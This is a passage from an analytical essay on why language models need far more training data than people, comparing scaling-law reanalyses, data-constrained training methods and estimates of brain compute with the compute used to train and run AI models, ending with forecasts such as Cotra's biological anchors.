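Patel's argument doesn't give a reliable ratio, however. Companies want a model to be dependable across thousands of variations of a task, while a new employee may learn only the ones her office needs. The employee also gets many corrections from colleagues that nobody counts. Patel doesn't cite an experiment in which a person and a pretrained model learn the same professional skill from the same examples. Such an experiment would have to test what the model retains after the prompt is removed.

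Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that this was more fundamental than the training methods companies use. He accepted that evolution may explain much of our ability to see, hear and move, since our ancestors needed these skills for millions of years. He recalled that at the age of five, though he spent most of his time at home, he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, he argued, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning.

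New skills can depend on old abilities. A programmer uses language, memory and a sense of cause and effect, all much older than computers. Sutskever's argument rules out a specific innate talent for programming, but not general priors that make many new skills easier. He also made it before language models progressed rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, which narrowed the gap with humans on at least one kind of new task.

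### How much do priors explain?

Priors probably explain most of the human advantage in short tests such as learning a new video game. People took about ten times as long to learn a game when it was changed so that they couldn't use some of their prior knowledge. EMPA, a program given suitable concepts, learned at about human speed, while DDQN was often more than a thousand times slower. Some of EMPA's advantage came from how it explores and plans, so the comparison with DDQN overstates the effect of priors.

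Evolution and earlier experience explain much less of the difference over a whole lifetime than they do for a single skill. A teenager learns to drive quickly because of the sixteen years before her first lesson, but her brain had to learn from those years too, and from far fewer words than a language model reads. Over a lifetime, the only head start is what evolution provides, which has to fit in the genome, a few hundred megabytes at most. That is enough to specify useful wiring and reward signals, which might greatly reduce the data a brain needs, but nobody has measured by how much.

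The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap disappears in fair comparisons. This is reasonable for new games, but the evidence doesn't yet support it for language or professional skills. Any of the gap that priors can't explain must come from something else, such as a better learning method, more computation per sample, or the brain's much larger number of connections.

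## Can extra computation make up for missing data?

A human brain has more connections than any language model has parameters, and on the central estimate it performs far more operations for each word a person hears. Either difference might help people learn from few words. If so, machines might also be able to make up for missing data with extra computation. Researchers have tested this by training networks that are very large for the amount of text they get, and by training networks on the same text many times.

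### Many connections and little experience

Geoffrey Hinton has pointed to the difference in connections for years. In an interview when GPT-3 was still considered a very large model, he said that people have a huge number of parameters compared with the amount of data they get. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 0.6 parameters per token. A person who encounters 200 million words, or about 270 million tokens, has some 370,000 synapses per token. Even counting the 240 billion tokens' worth of signals that reach the visual cortex by adulthood, a person has about 400 synapses per token.

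Digital Scholarship quotes Hinton as later telling the journalist Scott Pelley that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a brain, yet knew far more than a person does. He took this as a sign that they have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". This is compatible with his earlier remark, since a language model stores more knowledge per connection and a person learns more per word, perhaps because the brain has so many connections.

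Byrnes considers this explanation coherent and says it is popular among people who work on language models, but he rejects it because brains differ from very large language models in many other ways. For example, brains keep learning throughout life, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. How much data extra parameters save a language model is a separate question.

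### How much data a bigger network saves

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a scaling law to the results, which people usually call the Chinchilla law after a model that the team built to test its findings:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

This formula adds a term for the model's size to the one for data alone. L is again the model's error, or loss, D is the number of training tokens, and N is the number of parameters. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A ÷ N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B ÷ D^β is the extra loss from too little training. The researchers chose E, A, B, α and β to match their results.

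The two extra losses are separate terms in a sum, so adding parameters can reduce only the loss from having too few of them. This limits how much data a larger model can save. We can calculate the limit for a compute-optimal model, one that reaches the lowest possible loss for its training compute.

1. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. With a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the data.
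2. The best split is the point where moving a little of the budget either way no longer lowers the loss. At that point α × (A ÷ N^α) = β × (B ÷ D^β).
3. Call the data loss Q. The parameter loss is then (β ÷ α) × Q, and the two together are (1 + β ÷ α) × Q.
4. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The parameter loss vanishes, so the data loss can rise from Q to (1 + β ÷ α) × Q before the model does worse than the original.
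5. Cutting the data by a factor s multiplies the data loss by s^β. The largest cut that leaves the total loss unchanged is therefore

s = (1 + β ÷ α)^(1 ÷ β).

The answer depends only on the two exponents, and researchers have disagreed about these. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 of the original runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart, and refitted the law. Their constants differed from the original ones, partly because the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of that team's lead authors confirmed. The original constants implied that a compute-optimal model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones implied about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for the Chinchilla model.

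| Constants | α | β | Largest saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with five unusual runs included | 0.345 | 0.452 | 6.4 times |

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the points again with a more precise method and agreed with Besiroglu and colleagues that the original team had understated its uncertainty. But the remaining uncertainty hardly affects the saving. Both reanalyses found that α and β are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the formula becomes 2^(1 ÷ β), and β would have to be about 0.06 for the saving to reach 100,000.

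Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast uses this calculation to argue that size can't explain human learning. Even with infinitely many parameters, a model would still need about a tenth of the data, but he thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample efficient than models. He concludes that people are on a "different scaling curve altogether".

The brain is finite, so it would save less data than the limit. If each synapse corresponds to one parameter, a brain with 100 trillion synapses is 20 times as large as the 5-trillion-parameter models that Patel treats as typical of the frontier. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a larger model would need the following amounts of data and compute to reach the same loss.

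| Parameters, compared with the compute-optimal model | Data needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1/1.7 | 1.1 times |
| 20 times | 1/4.1 | 4.8 times |
| 200 times | 1/5.7 | 35 times |
| Unlimited | 1/7.1 | Unlimited |

Doubling a model's size cuts the data it needs by more than 40 per cent and raises its compute by only 15 per cent, but further cuts in data soon take much more compute. A model the size of the brain would need about a quarter as much text and five times as much compute. The gap in words between models and people is about 100,000-fold, so such a model would still need more than 20,000 times as many words as a person.

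### Does the law apply to brains?

Applying the Chinchilla law to a person means extending it far beyond its data, to many more parameters and far fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A brain has 6,000 times as many connections as the largest of these models has parameters, and a person encounters about a twentieth of the smallest number of tokens they used.

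The scaling law fits worst for the training runs most like the brain, which have little data per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter whose loss was much higher than the law predicted, and left them out of their main fit. Some of these models had losses up to 70 per cent higher than others trained with similar compute. A person has fewer than 3 tokens per million synapses, so if the trend continued, a network with a similar ratio would do far worse than the law predicts.

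Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, explain why the law fails there. It assumes that adding parameters always lowers the loss. In practice a network that is very large for its data can memorise its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones, which is called overfitting. The law also can't tell a model that reads a billion different tokens from one that reads a hundred million tokens ten times. They propose a replacement:

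L = E + (L₀ − E) × h ÷ (1 + h), where h = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ T^β + c × N^γ ÷ D^δ

D is the number of distinct examples, and T is the number of examples the model sees, including repeats. The three parts of h stand for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. The predicted loss can never exceed L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing. In tests that included language, images and physics, the new formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons with older formulas. It also predicts a best model size for any fixed amount of data, beyond which a larger network does worse however long it trains.

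This seems to make the case against brain size even stronger than Patel's, but it holds only for a particular training recipe. As Bryant and Liu note, a different recipe changes the constants and can prevent much of the overfitting.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for a training recipe that uses extra computation to get better results from limited data. They gave models only 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words, or roughly what a person encounters in childhood. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then increased weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters toward zero and discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, performance improved with each increase in model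 size they tried, up to a ratio of parameters to tokens 140 times larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

But the improvement ran out quickly. The loss followed the formula

L = 3.43 + 0.05 ÷ N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters has a loss of about 3.47 on this formula, and one with 100 trillion, as many as the brain has synapses, would have a loss of 3.43. With about as many words as a person gets, then, nearly all the benefit of size arrives by a few billion parameters. We can't rule out that size matters more for a learner that works differently, as the brain may. However, neither the original law nor the improved recipe suggests that a brain-sized language model would learn like a person.

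A better learner, on what Patel calls a different curve, could have the same exponents and a smaller B, so that scarce data would raise its loss less. For an unlimited model to match a compute-optimal one using 100,000 times less data, B would have to be about 33 times smaller. With 1,000 times less data, B would have to be about six times smaller. The second figure may be more relevant, since a person doesn't learn everything a language model learns from its corpus and so doesn't need to match its loss. Kim and colleagues found that changing the recipe can lower B, but their best recipe lowered it by only about a third.

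### Computation per word

The brain also has more time to work on each word. Dividing its lifetime compute by the words a person meets gives

1e24 FLOP ÷ 2e8 words = 5e15 FLOP per word.

Hoffmann and colleagues report that DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model it described in 2021, with 5.76e23 FLOP on 300 billion tokens. That is 1.9e12 FLOP per token, or about 2.6e12 per word. On these figures, the brain uses about 2,000 times as much compute per word.

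Training Gopher took a little over half the compute a brain uses in a lifetime, although Gopher was trained on about 1,100 times as many words as a person encounters. Training used less compute per word, which roughly offset the larger number of words.

The figure of 2,000 depends heavily on the model and on the estimate of the brain's computing rate. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used about 5.6e11 FLOP per word, so the brain's advantage over it in compute per word is a factor of about 9,000. A model that used 5 trillion parameters on every token would need about 4e13 FLOP per word, which reduces the advantage to a factor of about 125. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would increase the advantage again. Across the range of plausible rates for the brain, its advantage over Gopher is anywhere from 20 to 200,000.

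The brain also does much more than process language. A person lives for about five seconds per word they meet, but at 2.5 words a second, 200 million words take up only 8 per cent of that time. If we count only the time spent on words, the brain uses 4e14 FLOP on each, about 160 times as much as Gopher. Some of that computation also goes to seeing, moving and keeping the body going. But a person may go on learning from a conversation while thinking about it later, which this count leaves out.

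So the brain probably uses more computation on each word, by a factor somewhere between about ten and many thousands. Whether that makes it sample efficient depends on what a learner can do with the extra computation, which researchers have recently started to measure in machines.

### Spending more compute on a small corpus

Developers now have a reason to build models that learn more from less text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining quadruples each year. A developer who runs out of new text has to find another use for the compute.

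The simplest way to use extra computation in place of missing data is to train on the same text repeatedly. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that going over a corpus up to about four times works almost as well as having four times as much text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the formula that came from this work, which counts a repeated token as a fraction of a new one, with the fraction shrinking at each repeat. The formula predicts that the loss keeps falling however often the model repeats its data, but in experiments by Kim and colleagues the loss eventually rose. They note that Muennighoff and colleagues had removed most of the runs that overfitted before fitting the formula.

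Kim and colleagues combined repeated training on the same text with heavier weight decay and with ensembles. An ensemble is a group of models, trained separately on the same text, whose predictions are averaged. Each model learns slightly different patterns, so the averaged predictions are better than those of any one model. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the researchers expected a single model of unlimited size to do.

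Each gain is measured by how much more text the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss, with its model size and number of passes over the text tuned. The best single model matched the usual recipe trained on 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched it at 3.75 times. Extending the trends to unlimited parameters and unlimited models gives 5.17 times, but this figure is less certain because it is extrapolated from models of four sizes. If it is right, this approach can't substitute for more than about five times as much text, however much compute developers use.

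The same paper reports a gain of 17.5 times in a different setting, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers further trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2. But the single model used another team's default settings. A smaller batch size, meaning fewer examples between adjustments of the parameters, had already raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5. With equally good settings, the model trained on all the text might have done much better too.

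qlabs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the problem into a public contest. Contestants train a model on the same 100 million tokens of web text, about 75 million words, and the lowest loss on new text wins. An unlimited track has almost no restriction on compute, and others allow a server with eight H100 chips to run for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours.

The organisers' first entry, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, took 47 minutes and reached a loss of 3.402. By late April 2026 the one-hour record had fallen to 3.195, through changes such as shuffling the text on every pass and averaging the parameters from different points in training. The unlimited record was 3.001, from a large ensemble that trained for 68 hours on four servers. About half the improvement in the unlimited track could therefore be achieved with almost no extra compute.

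In March, qlabs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, had matched what a standard model would need a billion tokens to achieve. The records that contestants set between 13 March and 19 March, the day of the announcement, took between 39 and 88 hours of server time. According to the contest's rules, one hour provides about 100 times the compute a standard model needs for a single pass over the 100 million tokens. A single pass over a billion tokens would therefore take about six minutes, so the entries used roughly 400 to 900 times as much compute to cut the data needed by a factor of ten.

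These entries used 4,000 to 9,000 times as much computation per token as the standard model, but needed only ten times fewer tokens. The brain uses perhaps 2,000 times as much computation per word as Gopher and needs about 1,100 times fewer words. If the brain gets its sample efficiency from this extra computation, it saves far more data for the computation it uses than these entries did.

Contestants haven't yet used as much compute per word as a brain does, though. An H100 can perform about 1e15 FLOP/s in training, the same as the central estimate for a brain. The April record used 2,176 hours of chip time, or about 91 days on one chip. That is at most 1e14 FLOP per word, about a fiftieth of the brain's figure. Nobody knows how much further the loss would fall if a model trained for years on 75 million words. The limit that Kim and colleagues calculated suggests that their methods would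 gain little from more compute, but contestants have kept finding new methods.

### Making new training data

A learner can also use computation to generate new training examples. Kim and colleagues had a trained model write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The new model had a lower loss than the first, even though the first had learned only from that corpus. The researchers suggest that this works like an implicit ensemble, because the new model combines what the first model learned with what it learns itself.

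Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining is a more elaborate version. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the steps.

1. A program searches the corpus for pairs of related documents, such as two articles about the same event.
2. A language model trains on these pairs until it can write the second document of a pair when it gets the first.
3. It then writes new documents based on those in the corpus, and developers add them to the training data.

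Ordinary training treats each document separately, so a model doesn't practise relating one account of a subject to another. Training on pairs of related documents gives it that practice. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) compared this method with repeating the corpus, using the same compute for the main training runs. The method produced about 43 per cent of the improvement in answering questions that a model would get from 20 times as much original text. It also needs further compute to find the pairs and write new documents.

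The method helped less in the larger runs, at least for predicting text. In the smaller runs, it improved perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, by about half as much as the extra original text would. In the larger runs, it improved perplexity by less than a fifth as much. The method may therefore help less as developers approach the scale of leading models.

At least one technique seems to save both data and compute. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on patterns generated by cellular automata before training them on language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that each change according to their neighbours, and here a small neural network sets the rule for those changes. Each sequence follows a different rule, so a model must work out the rule from the earlier part of the sequence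 to predict what comes next.

After training on 164 million tokens of these patterns, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters learned language up to 1.6 times faster and performed up to 6 per cent better than models that skipped this step. The patterns helped more than 1.6 billion tokens of good text used in the same way, and took less compute. They contain no facts about the world, so they probably teach the model how to find rules in its context. In that respect they are more like a prior from evolution than additional experience. A 1.6-fold speed-up is tiny compared with a 100,000-fold gap, but it shows that better sample efficiency doesn't always require more compute.

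### Does imagined practice count as experience?

Byrnes objects to treating all these savings as evidence about the gap between people and machines. He says AlphaZero learned from 40 million games against itself. If somebody showed that it needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and could simulate the other 39,999,900, he would find that interesting but still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He takes the same view of Atari agents that train in world models and language models that train on their corpus several times.

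Byrnes's reason is that people have to fit imagined practice into the same limited time as new experience. Someone who plays chess in his head or goes over yesterday's embarrassing remark is paying little attention to what is happening around him, so the replay takes the place of new experience. Byrnes accepts that repetition and imagined practice are useful to a developer who has plenty of compute and little data, but he thinks they are mostly irrelevant to comparing how brains and machines learn.

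His way of counting makes a large difference to some of the best results. ELC-BERT, the BabyLM winner that came close to people on grammar, trained on its 100 million words more than 450 times. If every pass counts, it needed 45 billion words, or 450 times as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. A person couldn't repeat her experience nearly that often at normal speed. If she heard 2.5 words every second from birth to adulthood, even while asleep, she would hear about 2.5 billion words, 12 times the number she actually meets.

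The limit would be higher if the brain replayed experience much faster than it happened. Another commenter suggested to Byrnes that most human mental simulation might be unconscious and run orders of magnitude faster than the events it simulates. Byrnes replied that he didn't find this plausible, but gave no reasons in that exchange. If the commenter is right, the brain might work somewhat like EfficientZero or ELC-BERT, and part of the human advantage would come from practice that nobody can observe.

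Both ways of counting are reasonable for different questions. If we want to know how much data a learner has to collect from the world, we should count only real experience, and repetition makes machines look much better. Byrnes has a strong case for counting every pass when we want to know how good the learning method is. The choice doesn't affect the comparison of compute, because a model's training compute already includes every repeated and imagined example, and the brain's 1e24 FLOP already includes daydreaming and sleep.

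## Does inefficient learning raise the cost of training a machine, of running it, or both?

Inefficient learning could make a machine need more operations than a brain during training, while it runs, or both. The compute needed to run the machine depends largely on how often it has to learn something new and how large a model it needs to store what it has learned.

### Training totals and a brain's lifetime

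Few developers publish their training compute, so most of the available figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. If a developer discloses the size of the model and its corpus, Epoch's researchers can calculate the total. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × 4.05e11 × 1.5e13 = 3.6e25 FLOP,

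close to Epoch's 3.8e25. For GPT-4 they worked from the number of chips and the length of the run. For some other models they could only infer the compute from benchmark scores. When they tried that method on models whose totals they already knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The table shows some of these estimates divided by the central, low and high figures for lifetime compute that follow from the range Carlsmith found plausible.

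| Model | Training compute | Brain lifetimes, central (1e24 FLOP) | Low (1e22 FLOP) | High (1e26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1e25 FLOP | 21 | 2,100 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8e25 FLOP | 38 | 3,800 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4e25 FLOP | 64 | 6,400 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5e26 FLOP | 150 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6e26 FLOP | 460 | 46,000 | 4.6 |
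| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5e26 FLOP | 500 | 50,000 | 5 |

On the central estimate, all six models took more compute to train than a brain uses from birth to adulthood. Gopher, from 2021, took a little over half a lifetime of brain compute. But Grok 4 could have taken anywhere from 5 to 50,000 lifetimes, depending on the brain's true rate of computation, and at the highest estimate of that rate, GPT-4 took a fifth of a lifetime. The errors in the estimates of the models' training compute are much smaller. Epoch AI puts the Grok 4 run at 246 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $490 million. It warns that it relied on public statements from xAI, which are often vague.

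In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. No research institute appears to have published an estimate for the closed models released in 2026, and some of them are probably larger, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows training compute for leading language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. Writers on LessWrong have made guesses. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3e27 FLOP, or 1,300 lifetimes, for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic. *My picture of the present in AI* contains a similar guess of 1e27. It reasons that such a run would suit a model that uses 1.2 trillion parameters on each token and trains on 120 tokens for each of them:

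6 × 1.2e12 × (120 × 1.2e12) = 1.04e27 FLOP.

This calculation assumes an amount of compute and works out what size of model would use it well. It isn't evidence that Anthropic used that much.

All these totals leave out most of the computation used to develop a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If operations were proportional to spending, producing a model would take four to ten times as many operations as its final run. The true multiple is probably lower, because chips stand idle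 more often during experiments.

If we compare training with the compute a brain uses over a lifetime, it is fairer to count only the final training run and leave out the experiments before it. Researchers use those experiments to search for a good way to learn, as evolution did, and the lifetime figure doesn't include evolution.

Even so, the ratio of 500 reflects the compute xAI used with the methods it had, not necessarily the compute that Grok 4's level of performance requires. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

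### What a finished model uses

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* provides the figures for a comparison with running compute. Its authors estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters on each token. At two FLOP per parameter, it needs 1e11 to 6e11 FLOP per token. On software tasks that take a person an hour, from tests by the research organisation METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An hour's work therefore takes it between

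1e5 tokens × 1e11 FLOP = 1e16 FLOP

and

1e6 tokens × 6e11 FLOP = 6e17 FLOP.

On the central estimate, a brain performs 3.6e18 FLOP in an hour, so GPT-5 does the same task with 6 to 360 times fewer operations. If the brain's rate is at the low end, 1e13 FLOP/s, GPT-5 uses from about a quarter as many operations as a brain to 17 times as many.

Epoch's researchers tried a second method. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 30,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 could produce that many tokens with 3e15 to 1.8e16 FLOP, which would be 200 to 1,200 times fewer operations than a brain performs in an hour. But this method assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, which the researchers doubted.

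Counting operations also understates the hardware that a model needs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch assumed that chips running models reach only 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed. If we include the idle capacity, an hour's work takes between 3e16 and 1.2e19 FLOP, and the upper figure is about three times what a brain performs in an hour. Milkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert labour on tasks that models already solve. At the chip's peak speed, that is 1.8e18 FLOP, which is within this range and equals half an hour of a brain's work.

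From these figures, Epoch's researchers estimated that OpenAI had enough chips to run about 7 million "digital workers", though the true number could be from 400,000 to 300 million. They compared this with an older method, which divides the chips' output of 1e25 FLOP a day by a brain's computing rate and gives about 100,000 workers. Their estimate is 70 times larger, not around 500 times as they wrote. The older method also assumes each brain works day and night. With an eight-hour day it gives about 350,000 workers, and the difference falls to a factor of 20.

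So GPT-5 probably does this kind of work with fewer operations than a brain, even though its training took trillions of tokens. The extra samples added operations during training, but they don't add any when the model uses the skill. But this comparison covers only what the model can already do. Epoch's researchers noted that people can do many tasks that current models can't, no matter how much compute is used to run them.

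### More data can make a model cheaper to run

Inefficient learning could still increase the compute needed to run a model if it forced developers to build larger models, because a model with twice as many parameters needs twice as many operations per token. We can use the Chinchilla law, with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, to calculate how compute changes when a developer makes a compute-optimal model larger or smaller but keeps its error the same.

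| Parameters | Training data | Training compute | Running compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 1/1.7 | 1.15 times | 2 times |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Half as many | 2.5 times | 1.26 times | 1/2 |
| A quarter as many | 18 times | 4.5 times | 1/4 |

A developer who is short of data needs a larger model to reach the same performance, and that model uses more compute for every token it generates. With plenty of data, a smaller model is enough, but the scaling law predicts that below about a seventh of the original size, no amount of data would make up for the missing parameters.

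For a popular model, using more compute to train a smaller version saves much more compute than it adds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and half for running models. If final training runs took a tenth of the research and development half, as in 2024, they used about 5 per cent of the total. Increasing their compute by a quarter would add about 1 per cent to the total, while halving the size of OpenAI's models would save about 25 per cent. OpenAI seems to have made a similar choice with GPT-5. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

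Part of the gap in words between models and people may therefore come from developers' efforts to cut running costs. They train a small model on more text than a larger one would need, which makes its training look less sample efficient. The brain, by contrast, learns from very few words and has 300 to 20,000 times as many synapses as GPT-5 uses parameters on each token. Developers of driving software probably make the same trade as developers of small language models, since the network has to fit on a computer in the car and the companies can collect more miles.

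This only works while there is more data to use. If developers run out of new text, or want a skill for which little data exists, they may have to use larger models, which cost more to run.

### Spreading the cost of training over many copies

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines a person who must read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train him, because he would reach retirement age early in his education and, even once trained, could work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model this way because it can use an enormous amount of computation at once and then use the trained model in billions of sessions. Patel concludes that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient in training" models "and still be wildly in the green".

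A rough calculation supports him. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in all. The model in this example has Grok 4's training total and does the work of Epoch's 7 million digital workers, each working eight hours a day for a year, or 2e10 hours in all. The training total and the number of workers belong to different companies, but Grok 4's total is well above GPT-5's, so the example, if anything, overstates the model's training compute per hour of work.

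| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on learning | 1e24 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP |
| Hours of work | 8e4 | 2e10 |
| Learning, per hour of work | 1.25e19 FLOP | 2.5e16 FLOP |
| Doing the work, per hour | 3.6e18 FLOP | 1.8e17 FLOP |
| Total per hour of work | 1.6e19 FLOP | 2e17 FLOP |

The model uses 500 times as much compute to learn as the person does. Spread over all the work each one does, the model's learning compute is 1/500 of the person's per hour. Including the compute for the work itself, the model uses about 1/80 as much per hour. Its learning compute per hour would equal the person's after 500 careers' worth of work, or 40 million hours, which 7 million copies would complete in less than a day.

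The model uses less compute than the person under some changes to the assumptions, but not all. If we multiply the training total by ten to cover experiments, the person still uses nearly 40 times as much compute as the model. If OpenAI could run only 400,000 digital workers, each hour of work would take far more compute, and the person would use only four or five times as much as the model. But if the brain's rate is at the low end of Carlsmith's range, the person's total falls to 1.6e17 FLOP, slightly less than the model's.

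The example also assumes the model is used for only a year, because developers keep replacing their models. A person's education lasts a whole career, while a company that trains a new model every year has to repeat the learning each time. That is one reason OpenAI still uses about as much compute to make models as to run them.

The model is clearly cheaper than a person for tasks it can do. Epoch's researchers estimated that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100 and that GPT-5 could do the same job for $1 to $10.

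### Work that few others share

The calculation depends on the 20 billion hours. The compute for a single use of a skill is

(compute to learn the skill ÷ number of uses) + compute to do the task,

so a model that learns inefficiently needs many uses to make up for it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an insurer wants a model to learn its own procedure for settling claims, and that a claim takes a person an hour. The model practises on 1,000 old claims and makes 1,000 attempts at each, at 1.8e17 FLOP an attempt. That takes 1.8e23 FLOP. Each claim it then settles takes about 3.4e18 FLOP less than a brain would use, so it has to settle about 53,000 claims before it comes out ahead. A hundred offices with ten such claims a week would get there in a year. A single office would need a century.

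Patel accepts that this limits his case. AI companies are betting that office workers mostly do common tasks, which developers can add to the training data one by one, and he takes the companies' revenue as a sign that doing so is worth a great deal. Some jobs, like those of bank tellers and travel agents, were predictable enough for machines to take over many of the tasks long ago. But he thinks people in other jobs, including software engineering, deal every day with problems unlike anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

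In such jobs the worker has to learn while working, so inefficient learning can raise running compute. The brain's 1e15 FLOP/s already includes whatever it does to learn from the day's events. GPT-5 uses about 1.8e17 FLOP for an hour of work, so it could use about 19 times that much to learn from each hour before it used more than a brain. That would be enough for a model that could learn from one attempt and a few passes over the record, but not nearly enough for today's reinforcement learning. At 200 to 2,000 attempts for each one-hour task, the model would perform as many operations as a brain does in 10 to 100 hours. A model that had to do this for every new task would need far more compute than a person, however little it used once trained.

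There are two ways around this. One is to put the firm's instructions and past cases in the prompt, which requires no training but has to be repeated in every session and is limited by the model's context window. The other is to pool the learning. Epoch's researchers pointed out that millions of digital workers could share what each learned on the job, and so learn much faster than people do. This brings the sharing back only for lessons that are useful elsewhere and that customers let the developer keep. The insurer may not want its competitors to have a model that knows how it settles claims.

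A model can use more compute to attempt a proof a thousand times, but not to negotiate with the same customer a thousand times. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that most valuable work is like the negotiation. Programmers left their work online, but for most other jobs the web contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks even a huge gain in sample efficiency would be useless where the relevant data doesn't exist. He also doubts that simulations can replace this data, because a model can't check its progress without access to the real task. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, for example, maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. Reed expects models to learn jobs that lack this data only by doing them in the real economy, slowly and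 at considerable expense.

Reed is right that no learner can practise in advance on data that nobody has. But that makes sample efficiency more important once a model starts work, because a model that can learn a job from ten cases will master it long before one that needs ten thousand. A new employee also starts without such data, and usually learns how the office works within weeks.

According to Patel, the companies plan to get past this problem by automating AI research and then having the automated researchers make learning more efficient. Reed suspects that the automated researchers couldn't do this inside a data centre, because they would lack a varied set of real problems on which to compare learning methods. Whether he is right depends partly on how well learning methods that work in games and simulations carry over to office work, which nobody has yet tested on a large scale.

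## How much extra compute have forecasters allowed for inefficient learning?

Forecasters who use the brain to predict how much compute a capable machine will need must estimate how much less efficiently the machine learns. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). According to Epoch AI's summary, she meant a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

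Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to do it. She made six estimates, each based on a biological quantity she called an anchor, and gave each a probability of being about right. She gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that even the largest estimate was too low. Dividing an estimate by the lifetime compute of 1e24 FLOP gives its inefficiency factor, the number of brain lifetimes of compute that training would take under that estimate.

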